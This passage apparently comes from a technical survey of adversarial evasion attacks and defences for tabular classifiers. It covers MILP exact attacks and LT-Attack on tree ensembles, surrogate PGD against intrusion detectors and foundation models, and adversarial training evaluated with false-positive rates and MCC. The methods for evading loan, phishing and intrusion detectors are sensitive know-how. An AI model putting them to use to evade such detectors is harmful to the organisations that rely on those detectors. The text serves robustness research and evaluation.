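The original row is (0.30, 0.70), with a total of 1.5. Raising x₁ by 0.01 leaves the total at 1.5, and so does any other small change. The gradient is zero everywhere except on the thresholds, where it doesn't exist, so PGD doesn't move the row. Raising x₁ by 0.10 brings the total to −0.3 and flips the decision, while lowering x₂ by the same amount only brings it to 0.4. The gradient is zero for both features, so it doesn't show that x₁ is the better feature to attack.

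A random start changes this less than it seems to, because the row stays where it starts and PGD with restarts is just random sampling. With ε = 0.15, PGD picks a starting value for x₁ between 0.15 and 0.45, which is 0.40 or higher one time in six, so 20 restarts would flip the decision about 97% of the time. But if a flip required five features to cross a threshold together, each with the same one-in-six chance, a random start would succeed once in 7,776 attempts.

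*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) describes an intrusion detector that combines several kinds of model. It gives the "largely uninformative" gradients of trees as a reason for including XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosted ensemble. The gradients are uninformative, but this is gradient masking, which doesn't move the nearest adversarial example any further away.

### The exact attack

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) expresses the search for the nearest adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which commercial solvers can handle. A MILP is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

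The variables describe the row's path through the trees. Each threshold test has a predicate variable p, which is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Each leaf has a leaf variable ℓ, which is 1 if the row ends there and 0 otherwise. In the example, p₁ stands for "x₁ is under 0.40" and p₂ for "x₂ is over 0.60". Tree 1 has leaves ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and tree 2 has leaves ℓ₃ and ℓ₄. The constraints are

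ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = 1,  ℓ₁ = p₁,

ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ = 1,  ℓ₃ = p₂,

1.0·ℓ₁ − 0.8·ℓ₂ + 0.5·ℓ₃ − 0.6·ℓ₄ ≤ 0.

The first two lines are the leaf-consistency constraints, which select exactly one leaf in each tree and make it agree with the tests. The last line requires the ensemble to reject the row.

Deeper trees need a pair of inequalities for every test below the root:

(sum of leaves on the true side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of leaves on the false side).

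If the row ends in a leaf on the true side, p must be 1, and if it ends on the false side, p must be 0. If the row never reaches the test, both sums are zero and this pair of constraints leaves p free. Other constraints link tests of the same feature. For example, if another tree tests whether x₁ is under 0.50, with variable q, then p₁ ≤ q, because any value under 0.40 is also under 0.50.

The objective is the distance from the original row, written in terms of the predicate variables. Leaving the region x₁ < 0.40 costs at least 0.10, and so does leaving x₂ > 0.60. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the changes, the solver minimises

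0.10·(1 − p₁) + 0.10·(1 − p₂).

Only two combinations satisfy the constraints. Changing x₁ alone gives a distance of 0.10 and changing both features gives 0.20, so the minimum is 0.10. For L∞, the program adds a variable b that must be at least as large as each feature's change, and minimises b.

The answer is the true minimum because the program covers every possible row. There are infinitely many rows, but all rows in a region get the same prediction, so only the closest one matters. In that row, each feature either keeps its original value or moves to the nearest edge of the region. That leaves a finite number of distances, and the solver discards a group of regions only after proving that none of them contains a closer adversarial example. If time runs out, the solver still returns the best adversarial example it has found and a lower bound on the distance of any other, and the true minimum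 lies between the two distances.

Linear feature constraints can be added directly to the program. Kantchelian and colleagues show this for a one-hot category with K indicators. If pᵢ is 1 when indicator i is zero, the pᵢ must add up to K − 1. They also give each binary feature a single predicate variable, so a shift of 0.15 in a yes/no feature can't count as an attack, as it could in the phishing experiments of the previous section. The loan instalment is harder to include. At a fixed interest rate, it is proportional to the loan amount for each of the two loan terms, so it can be made linear, but the program would need extra variables for the feature values themselves.

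An exact search without feature constraints is still useful, because dropping the constraints can never move the nearest adversarial example farther away. If no unconstrained change within the budget can flip a row's prediction, then no constrained attacker with the same budget can flip it either.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared standard models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s and found that boosted trees and random forests could be fooled with the smallest changes. The neural network's distances came from PGD, so they are upper bounds and may overstate its robustness. But the linear models and an ensemble of linear classifiers were also harder to fool than the trees, and their distances were exact, as the trees' were.

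### Where exact search becomes too slow

The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by converting 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies m clauses of three variables each. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs −m if the clause is false and +1 if it is true. The total is positive only if every clause is true, so finding any row with a positive total solves the 3-SAT problem. Finding such a row is therefore hard even if it doesn't have to be the nearest one.

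Exact search on ordinary ensembles is often much faster than the worst case, but running times vary enormously. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) ran the exact attack on boosted trees in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*. It averaged 0.013 seconds a row on a small breast-cancer model and 52 minutes a row on a model trained on HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset. At that rate, 500 rows of HIGGS would take 18 days in sequence. The number of trees is a poor guide to running time. The HIGGS model has 300 trees of depth 8, while a digit model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 took under 30 seconds a row. Training on adversarial examples can also make the search harder. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver was still running after a day on a 1,000-tree model they had trained this way.

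Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, use a similar encoding to look for "glitches", places where the output drops and recovers, or rises and falls back, as a single feature increases slightly. In their example, a university rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. For most of the models they tried, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, their tool finished within about an hour and a half. It doesn't find the nearest adversarial example to a given row, so it isn't a faster evasion attack. But they found glitches in almost every model they examined, so an attack that moves features straight to the edge of the budget can miss a narrow interval where the decision changes. An exact search will find it.

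### Moving one leaf at a time

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues introduce LT-Attack, which gives up the guarantee to run faster. It represents a row by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves the row reaches, one per tree. Rows with the same tuple get the same prediction, and the shortest distance from the original row to a tuple's region is easy to calculate feature by feature.

The attack starts from a row that the model already misclassifies and repeatedly moves closer to the original row. At each step it checks the tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf, keeps those that are possible and still misclassified, and moves to the one nearest the original row. It stops when no such tuple is closer than the current one.

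In the two-tree example, suppose the search starts at (0.50, 0.50), where the total is −1.4. The nearest point to the original row in the starting point's region is (0.40, 0.60), at an L2 distance of 0.141. Changing tree 1's leaf gives a total of 0.4, which the ensemble approves, so the attack rules it out. Changing tree 2's leaf gives −0.3 and a nearest point of (0.40, 0.70), at a distance of 0.10, so the attack moves there. Neither remaining neighbour improves on this, so the attack stops, in this case at the true minimum.

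The attack is fast mostly because it skips a tree when the current point isn't on the edge of that tree's leaf region. Changing the leaf in that case can't bring the point closer to the original row. On an MNIST digit model with 784 features, the attack considered about 368 neighbours per step and stopped after about 159 steps. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump can need hundreds of full predictions to choose one direction.

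Zhang and colleagues compared the average L∞ distances of LT-Attack with the exact minimum for standard boosted trees:

| Dataset | LT-Attack distance ÷ exact minimum | LT-Attack, time per row | Exact attack, time per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| ijcnn | 1.06 | 0.007 s | 6.6 s |
| Forest cover | 1.14 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| HIGGS | 1.00 | 0.036 s | 52 min |
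| MNIST | 2.07 | 0.237 s | 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.15 | 0.370 s | 15 min |

On the three larger tabular datasets, the attack is hundreds to tens of thousands of times faster and finds changes at most 14% larger than the minimum. On images, its changes are about twice the minimum. Output-only attacks do worse on MNIST. HopSkipJump's changes are 8.36 times the minimum, and Cube, a random search that moves features to the edge of the budget, finds changes 4 times the minimum.

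These ratios matter most when the perturbation sizes are close to the chosen budget. On MNIST, the exact minimum perturbation averages 0.014, while LT-Attack's result averages 0.029. At ε = 0.02, an evaluation using LT-Attack could therefore count as robust many rows that the exact attack would flip.

LT-Attack's result also depends on where it starts. By default it tries 20 random starting points for each row and keeps the best result. Pigmans (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, varied this number on nine datasets. Average distances kept shrinking up to the largest number of starts tried, except on the breast-cancer data, where the attack reached the exact minimum. Even with 1,000 starts per row, the attack missed the exact minimum on most MNIST rows. Results from the best and worst starts for a single MNIST row could differ by as much as 0.8, with features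 scaled to a range of 1. Pigmans also tried other random distributions, fixed directions and reusing starting points that had worked on earlier rows, but none gave a large, consistent improvement. An evaluator can instead raise the number of starts until the result settles, then run the exact attack on a small sample of rows to measure the remaining gap to the minimum.

In tabular data, many trees often split on the same value. Crossing a shared threshold changes several leaves at once, so a search that can change only one leaf at a time would get stuck. Zhang and colleagues allow a move to change several leaves if a single threshold causes all the changes. Their attack also treats every feature as an unconstrained real number, so it could return a loan term that the lender doesn't offer, such as 45 months. Its results therefore need additional checks to confirm they describe possible loan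 applications.

### Reusing the features that change most often

An evaluation with a fixed budget only has to establish whether an adversarial example exists within ε, not find the nearest one. Veritas, which searches over compatible combinations of leaves, can take ε as given and look for the row in range where the model's confidence in the wrong class is highest. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found Veritas 25 to 60 times faster than LT-Attack on four XGBoost models, with the same success rate. Some of that difference arises because LT-Attack was also minimising the distance, which is a harder task.

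Their own method speeds up both veritas and the exact attack when an evaluator has thousands of rows to test. Adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. On two datasets they examined in detail, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. The method uses the first few hundred rows to count how often each feature changes, then selects between 5% and 40% of the features. For each later row, it holds the other features fixed and removes every branch that the row can no longer reach. For instance, if a tree splits on whether age is under 50 and the applicant's age is fixed at 55, the method removes the branch for applicants under 50.

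An adversarial example for the pruned ensemble also works on the full one, because the row never visits the missing branches. A failed search is inconclusive, since the attack might need one of the fixed features. Cascioli and colleagues therefore test two versions:

| Version | After a failed pruned search | Average speed-up | Largest speed-up | Share of findable adversarial examples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
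| Pruned | Stops | 9× | 36× | 90% on average |
| Mixed | Searches the full ensemble | 4× | 21× | 100% |

The mixed version leaves measured robust accuracy unchanged, so it is the better choice for an evaluation. It is unsuitable for measuring the minimum distance because it may accept an adversarial example that changes the selected features more than necessary. The speedup also varies. With veritas on a random forest for vehicle data, a third of the rows needed the full search, and the mixed version was only 1.1 times as fast. Datasets with fewer than 25 features showed no consistent benefit.

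The same pruning can enforce fixed features. If the lender's applicant can't change past defaults, an evaluator can remove every branch that requires a different number of them. If an exact search then finds no adversarial example, none exists for that applicant, because the pruned ensemble still covers every row the applicant can produce by changing the other features.

An exact attack can exceed a reasonable time limit even on a small ensemble. Cascioli and colleagues tried to attack 10,000 rows per dataset and stopped after six hours. On one medical dataset, the exact attack had not reached 64% of the rows, although they had reduced the random forest to 25 trees. Rows without an answer shouldn't count as either robust or vulnerable. If an exact attack flips 600 of 1,000 rows, proves 350 robust and leaves 50 undecided, robust accuracy lies between 35% and 40%.

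### Smoothing the thresholds

There are two ways to bring PGD to trees. One replaces each threshold with a sigmoid, a curve that moves gradually from 0 to 1. For tree 1, let

s = 1 / (1 + exp( (x₁ − 0.40) / T )).

The smoothed tree outputs 1.0·s − 0.8·(1 − s). The temperature T sets the width of the transition, and the smoothed tree approaches the original as T approaches zero. In a deeper tree, each leaf's weight is the product of the sigmoids along its path, and the output is the weighted sum of all the leaf values.

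The choice of T determines whether PGD gets a useful gradient. With both trees smoothed, the original row gives:

| T | Weight of the current leaf in each tree | Smoothed total | Gradient for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.881 | 1.15 | −3.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 1.50 | −0.008 |
| 0.001 | 1 after rounding | 1.50 | 0 after rounding |

At T = 0.05, PGD raises x₁ and lowers x₂. With ε = 0.10 it reaches (0.40, 0.60), where the real ensemble's total is −1.4. The smoothed total there is still +0.05, so an attacker who checked success on the smoothed model would discard a successful row. As with BPDA, the attacker should use the smoothed model only for the gradient and check the row at every step on the real ensemble.

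At T = 0.001, the row is so far from the threshold relative to T that the computed gradient is zero again. When T is large, leaves far outside the budget influence the search. Suppose a third tree gives −10 if x₁ is under 0.05, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.10, x₁ can't fall below 0.20, so the attack can't reach the −10 leaf. But at T = 1, that leaf changes the gradient for x₁ from −0.45 to about +2.0, and PGD moves x₁ down, away from the threshold it needs to cross. At T = 0.05, the gradient stays negative and PGD still finds the flip.

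Smoothing can also hide a narrow leaf. If the decision changes only over an interval much narrower than T, smoothing turns that interval into a broad, shallow dip, and PGD can step over the original interval. Running the attack at several temperatures and combining the results row by row reduces these errors.

### A surrogate network on three models

The other way to use PGD is to train a neural network to imitate the ensemble's probabilities, attack the network, and try the resulting rows on the ensemble. The attacker needs the ensemble's probabilities but not its thresholds, so the method works on any model that returns probabilities.

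Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used the same procedure against XGBoost, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. For each target, they trained a surrogate network with two hidden layers of 128 units to match the target's probabilities on clean rows. They then ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum on the surrogate, starting with a step size of ε/4 and halving it every ten steps. If each step has its full length, the steps add up to about 4.8ε, so the search isn't limited by the short total step length that weakened PGD in some of the earlier experiments. Finally, they ran each altered row through the original target and counted only the target's predictions.

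Nassiri and colleagues used two intrusion-detection datasets, CIC-IDS2017 with 75 features and N-BaIoT with 114. Before sampling, they removed duplicate rows (about 41% of N-BaIoT) and any feature that could separate the classes almost by itself. Each run used 1,000 test rows and 2,000 labelled rows, which served as training data for XGBoost and as context for the foundation models. Every result is an average over five runs.

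The experiment includes a control that many evaluations lack. For each ε, the researchers also added random noise to every feature, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. They report the gap, which is the share of initially correct rows that the attack flips minus the share that the noise flips. The published gaps are:

| Dataset | Target | Gap over random noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.385 at ε = 0.30, its largest |
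| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 at ε = 0.20, its largest |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 0.351 at ε = 0.05; 0.006 at ε = 0.50 |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 0.520 at ε = 0.10, its largest; 0.386 at ε = 0.50 |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.543 at ε = 0.30, its largest |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.001 at ε = 0.05; 0.514 at ε = 0.50 |

PGD on a surrogate can work against tree ensembles. On N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, it flipped 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, while noise flipped 26.1%.

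A small gap between the flip rates under attack and under noise doesn't mean that a model is robust. On CIC-IDS2017 at ε = 0.50, the attack flipped many of TabICL's predictions, but noise flipped nearly as many. Nassiri and colleagues read this as general sensitivity to perturbation, which is worse for a defender than a weakness that only an optimised attack can exploit. The gap would also be near zero if both the attack and the noise failed, so the two rates need to appear alongside it.

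The noise has the same budget as the attack but is usually smaller, because PGD tends to push features to the edge of the budget, while uniform noise moves each one half that distance on average. In the two-tree example with ε = 0.15, uniform noise flips the decision one time in six. Moving each feature by exactly 0.15 in a random direction flips it half the time, and moving them in the correct direction flips it every time. The attack's flip rate would therefore be 0.83 higher than that of uniform noise, with 0.33 coming from the size of the change and 0.50 from its direction. A control that moves every feature to a random edge of the budget would separate the two effects.

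The flip rates don't measure successful intrusions either. Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature, enforced no relations between features, and counted flips from harmless to attack as well as from attack to harmless. They describe the result as a weakness of the models in feature space and don't claim that real traffic could exploit it. They add that the largest budgets may be unrealistic for some features.

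### Agreement on clean rows

The surrogates made the same prediction as their targets on about 98% to 99% of clean rows. Nassiri and colleagues take this as reassurance that a poor match doesn't explain the results, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the targets were very accurate on clean data. Two binary classifiers that are each right on 99% of rows must agree on at least 98%, even if neither was trained to imitate the other.

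Agreement on clean rows also doesn't show that the surrogate's gradients are useful. PGD relies on the surrogate's slope at the original row and its behaviour at the altered rows, and agreement on clean rows tests neither. Suppose the clean data for the two-tree ensemble contains only rows near (0.20, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.30). A surrogate that uses only x₂ and approves when it is over 0.55 would agree with the ensemble on all of them. At (0.30, 0.70), this surrogate has no gradient for x₁, so PGD lowers x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. The surrogate soon rejects the row, but the ensemble's total never falls below 0.4. The attack fails at every budget, although changing x₁ by 0.10 would have succeeded.

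The useful evidence comes from running the altered rows through the real target. If the positive gaps on XGBoost are larger than the noise, they show that those surrogates often pointed towards real weaknesses. When an altered row doesn't fool the target, the target may be robust on that row, or the surrogate may have learned the wrong slope. An evaluator can make the second explanation less likely by training the surrogate on randomly perturbed rows as well as clean ones, and by measuring how often it agrees with the target on the altered rows.

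Veritas offers a more direct check for XGBoost. Cascioli and colleagues ran it on 10,000 rows against XGBoost models with 50 trees, which took under 20 minutes for each dataset and usually under a minute and a half. Running it on the models from the surrogate experiment, with the same rows and budgets, would show how many vulnerable rows the surrogate attack missed.

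## Defended neural networks and foundation models under attack

Most of the attacks described so far ran on models with no defence. For tabular networks, the defence with the most test results is adversarial training, which tries to solve a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(h(x + δ; θ), y) ], with δ in Δ(x).

Δ(x) is the set of changes that the attacker may make to row x, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the evasion attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered row. In practice, training alternates between the two, running a few steps of PGD on each batch of rows and then updating the weights once. PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If it finds a change that gives a loss of 0.5 on a row where another allowed change would give 3, training lowers the loss for the first change and may not lower it for the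 second.

### Feature constraints in the inner attack

For images, Δ is the same ball of radius ε around every input. For tables, Δ contains only the changes in that ball that produce a valid row, so it differs from row to row. The worst loss over this smaller set can't exceed the worst loss over the ball, so a network that is robust to every change in the ball is also robust to every valid change in it.

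That extra protection can reduce accuracy. If the inner attack on a loan application is allowed to erase a past default, training penalises the network for relying on defaults, even though they are a good predictor and no real applicant can change the credit bureau's file. Preventing the inner attack from changing such features avoids this loss of accuracy.

If the attack used in adversarial training must satisfy every constraint, it may find few adversarial examples. CAPGD never produced a valid one on the CTU botnet data, so training on its valid outputs would include few difficult rows. Rows that break the constraints can still be useful in training. Simonetto and colleagues trained networks on examples from PGD, which in its plain form ignores relations between features, and VIME's robust accuracy on CTU rose from 40.8% to 94.0%. The 94.0% may be too high, because the genetic search used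 to measure it ran for 100 generations, which was too short for the undefended RLN on the same dataset.

### CAA against adversarially trained networks

Simonetto and colleagues tested the trained networks with CAA, their combination of CAPGD and the genetic search MOEVA. CAA is stronger than the PGD used in training, but it ran with its usual settings and nobody fitted it to the defence. Each cell gives clean accuracy after adversarial training, then robust accuracy under CAA before and after it, in per cent:

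| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.9 / 8.9 / 56.7 | 95.2 / 10.8 / 56.2 | 93.4 / 49.5 / 69.8 | 94.3 / 58.0 / 90.0 | 99.5 / 11.0 / 91.8 |
| LCLD | 73.9 / 7.9 / 70.3 | 69.5 / 0.0 / 63.0 | 65.5 / 2.4 / 10.4 | 15.6 / 53.6 / 12.1 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.0 |
| WiDS | 77.3 / 45.9 / 65.1 | 78.0 / 60.9 / 66.6 | 72.1 / 50.3 / 52.1 | 62.6 / 63.8 / 45.2 | 98.4 / 5.3 / 58.4 |
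| CTU | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 97.3 / 94.0 / 97.1 | 95.1 / 40.8 / 94.0 | 95.1 / 95.3 / 95.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.2 |

On the loan data, adversarial training raised RLN's rate of correct rejections under attack from zero to 63.0%, while its clean accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. The same training did little for VIME, which reached 10.4% under attack. In a later test by Djilani and colleagues, an adversarially trained VIME scored 12.8% under CAPGD alone and 10.2% under the full CAA, so CAPGD's short gradient search is enough to defeat it.

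Training went wrong in a different way for STG and TabNet. STG's clean accuracy on the loan data fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's fell from 67.4% to 0.0%. TabNet's score of zero is due to the choice of rows and doesn't mean that the model would misclassify every row in the data.

### A score that covers one class

These accuracies cover only the class that an attacker wants to escape: rejected loans, phishing pages, botnet traffic and patients who died. On these rows, accuracy equals recall, the share of the class that the model flags. A model that flags more rows of every kind will therefore score higher, and one that flags everything, such as a loan model that rejects every applicant, will score 100% before and after any attack.

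To detect this, the evaluator also needs the false-positive rate, the share of harmless rows that the model flags. Another useful figure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures the correlation between predicted and true classes. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

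It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth, however often the model flags a row.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of more than 200 tabular networks, publish MCC, recall and overall accuracy for the clean test sets. The false-positive rates below follow from the recall and accuracy. Arrows show the effect of adversarial training:

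| Dataset and network | Robust accuracy (%) | False-positive rate (%) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 6 → 8 | 0.880 → 0.862 |
| URL, STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 | 0.839 → 0.734 |
| URL, TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 | 0.892 → 0.495 |
| LCLD, RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 37 → 39 | 0.255 → 0.245 |
| LCLD, STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 36 → 6 | 0.245 → 0.170 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 35 → 0 | 0.262 → 0.000 |
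| WiDS, STG | 63.8 → 45.2 | 22 → 10 | 0.361 → 0.424 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 5.3 → 58.4 | 22 → 98 | 0.365 → 0.003 |

TabNet on the intensive-care data is the clearest case. Its recall on clean data rose from 79.7% to 98.4% because it now predicts death for almost everyone. Out of 1,000 patients, about 90 die, and the network flags 89 of them along with roughly 895 of the 910 survivors, so its overall accuracy is 10.4%. On the loan data, the same architecture made the opposite error and approved every application, which gives a recall of zero and an overall accuracy of 79.9%.

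The gains of TabTransformer on phishing pages and RLN on loans remain meaningful, since their false-positive rates rose by only about two points. TabNet's 91.8% on phishing pages looks much worse because the network also flags 59% of legitimate sites.

Robust accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. STG's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data fell by almost 19 points, but its MCC on clean rows rose from 0.361 to 0.424. The model flags fewer patients, both correctly and incorrectly, so there were fewer correct warnings for the attack to overturn.

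Much of the damage adversarial training did to TabNet comes from a decision threshold that is too low. Training lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC) only from 0.870 to 0.835. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would make this TabNet usable again, but its robust accuracy at that threshold is unknown. A fair test would set each model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on clean data before attacking it.

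### What TabularBench adds

*TabularBench* extends the earlier experiments with synthetic data. Simonetto and colleagues used five generative models, including CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE, to produce up to 100 times as many rows as each real dataset contains. They also tried Cutmix, which combines half the features of one row with half those of another row of the same class. Every training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and adversarial training attacks half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones. All tests use real rows and CAA with an L2 budget of 0.5.

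Adding synthetic data to adversarial training rescued some of the networks that had failed on the loan data:

| Network | Synthetic data | Clean accuracy (%) | Under CAA (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | None | 65.5 | 10.4 | 35 |
| VIME | TVAE | 67.8 | 66.1 | 39 |
| VIME | CTGAN | 78.9 | 76.8 | 53 |
| STG | None | 15.6 | 12.1 | 6 |
| STG | Cutmix | 37.6 | 36.2 | 14 |
| STG | TVAE | 68.9 | 67.8 | 39 |
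| STG | CTGAN | 82.0 | 81.2 | 58 |

VIME with TVAE is probably the best evidence for augmentation. Its robust accuracy rose by almost 56 points, while its false-positive rate rose by about 4. CTGAN produced higher scores, but those networks reject more than half of the borrowers who would have repaid. Augmentation can also reduce robust accuracy. RLN's fell from 63.0% with adversarial training alone to 32.0% when GOGGLE's rows were added, though its false-positive rate also fell slightly.

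No method was best for every network. Cutmix, the simplest, was best in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. *TabularBench* names CTGAN as the best augmentation for clean performance on every dataset, but it ranks them by recall. With standard training on the loan data, CTGAN raised the recall of TabTransformer, RLN, VIME and STG but lowered the AUC of all four, so they became stricter but no better at telling good loans from bad ones.

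The same problem affects the claim that, for phishing pages, standard training with CTGAN or GOGGLE data can beat adversarial training without augmentation. The detailed results show only one such case, TabNet with CTGAN, at 94.8% against 91.8%. Both networks flag about 60% of legitimate sites.

*TabularBench* also reports that clean and robust accuracy are correlated after adversarial training with augmentation. On the loan data, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.76. A shared threshold effect could explain part of this, because a network that rejects more applicants scores higher on both measures. The STG rows above show this pattern, as clean accuracy, robust accuracy and false positives all rise from no augmentation to CTGAN.

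### An unconstrained attack can reverse the result

Simonetto and colleagues repeated each test with an attack that ignores relations between features. Under this attack, RLN's accuracy on phishing pages was 90.1% before adversarial training and 56.6% after it. An evaluator who had only this attack would conclude that the defence made the network less robust. Under CAA, the defence raised the same network's accuracy from 10.8% to 56.2%.

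TabTransformer shows the same reversal. After training, its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.8% under the attack that ignores constraints, but rose from 8.9% to 56.7% under CAA, which respects them. This is probably because the unconstrained attack produced mostly invalid rows against the undefended networks, and those count as failed attacks. Against the trained model, it did almost as well as CAA. An attack that works well on the defended model may therefore have been too weak on the undefended one, so the comparison needs a strong attack on both.

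### How hard the benchmark searched

*TabularBench* acknowledges that it does not adapt its attacks to each defence. This matters less for adversarial training, which adds nothing at prediction time that an attack would need to adapt to. It is still unclear whether the attacks on adversarially trained models searched for long enough.

On the phishing data, Simonetto and colleagues raised CAPGD's iterations from 10 to 100 and MOEVA's generations from 100 to 1,000. The best networks with adversarial training and augmentation remained robust, which makes their figures more credible. At ε = 5, ten times the usual perturbation limit, TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to 0% accuracy, while the best augmented version stayed above 40%. With a limit that large, an attacker should be able to change most decisions unless they are determined by features the attacker can't alter, so the search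 may have missed adversarial examples that exist.

The benchmark's malware results are weak evidence of robustness. All five networks kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under CAA without any defence, and *TabularBench* calls them completely robust. But the standard search was too short for some networks on CTU, which has 756 features. Each malware row has 24,222 features, most of which appear in every constraint, so the search may have been too short there too.

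### Two ways to defend a foundation model

The defender of a tabular foundation model can change either its weights or the labelled rows in its context. Djilani and colleagues tried both. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(h(x + δ | X_c, Y_c, θ), y) ],

where X_c and Y_c are the context rows and their labels. Adversarial in-context learning, or AICL, leaves the weights alone and looks for a change δ* to the context rows:

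min_δ* E[ max_δ L(h(x + δ | X_c + δ*, Y_c, θ), y) ].

Fine-tuning and AICL both divide the labelled rows into parts, hold one part out, and use the rest as context. An attack then alters the held-out rows to raise the model's loss. Fine-tuning updates the weights to lower the loss on these altered rows, whereas AICL adds the rows to the context with their correct labels, then moves on to the next part. Each new attack starts from the original row, so repeated rounds can't change it by more than the training budget of 0.3.

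Suppose the lender's context contains a past applicant who earned 42,000 and defaulted. AICL might replace this row with a copy that lists an income of 45,000 and keeps the label "reject". A new applicant who exaggerates their income in the same way would then resemble an example labelled "reject".

The AICL objective is to find context rows that lower the loss on other rows, but the procedure doesn't solve this directly. It inserts rows that the model got wrong. Djilani and colleagues prove that AICL converges, but the proof assumes that each replacement lowers the expected robust loss on held-out data, which is most of what a defender would want proved. They suggest enforcing this assumption by checking the loss after each replacement and retrying with a smaller step if it hasn't fallen, but the published algorithm doesn't include this check.

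### Results for both defences

The final attack was CAA with a budget of 0.5. For models hardened with CAA, this is the training attack with a larger budget. For models hardened with a gradient attack (CPGD or CAPGD), it is a stronger attack than the one used in training. Neither test was fitted to the defence. Robust accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and model | No defence | Fine-tuned, gradient attack | Fine-tuned, CAA | AICL, CAPGD | AICL, CAA |
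|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| LCLD, TabICL | 10.2 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| URL, TabICL | 20.2 | 16.8 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| WiDS, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| WiDS, TabICL | 30.5 | 14.8 | 32.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

The headline gain on the loan data, from 9.9% to 41.2%, compares two different models. The paper's appendix gives 9.9% as TabICL's accuracy without a defence, while 41.2% is TabPFNv2's accuracy with AICL. TabPFNv2's own accuracy rises from 9.0% to 41.2% with AICL, a gain of nearly the same size.

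This gain also passes the check that TabNet failed, because the defended model resists more manipulated applications without rejecting many more honest ones. On the full loan test set, AICL changed TabPFNv2's recall from 60.1% to 60.8% and its MCC from 0.254 to 0.250. Its false-positive rate, calculated as before, rose from about 30% to 31%.

Fine-tuning helped much less, and sometimes made the model weaker. The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, because Djilani and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for at most 20 epochs, which could have left the weights almost unchanged. Computing time doesn't explain the difference, since both defences took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on the loan data in the runs they timed.

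### Learning to resist only CAPGD

On the phishing data, training against a weak attack gave almost no protection against a stronger one. AICL with CAPGD raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under CAA rose only from 25.2% to 25.9%.

Almost all the successful attacks on the hardened model therefore came from MOEVA, which uses no gradients. This is a warning sign of masked gradients. Hardening with CAA improved the result under both attacks, but the warning sign remains, since TabICL kept 97.0% of phishing pages under CAPGD and only 75.6% under CAA. The 75.6% therefore depends almost entirely on how well MOEVA searched, and a better gradient attack might lower it.

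An adaptive attack on AICL could compute gradients with the original context and test the resulting rows on the model with the hardened context. The original context would serve the same purpose as the smooth approximation in BPDA. MOEVA could then start from the rows that came closest to succeeding. If the hardened context protects the model mainly by making its gradients less useful, this attack should find adversarial examples that CAPGD misses.

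### Two figures for the same defended network

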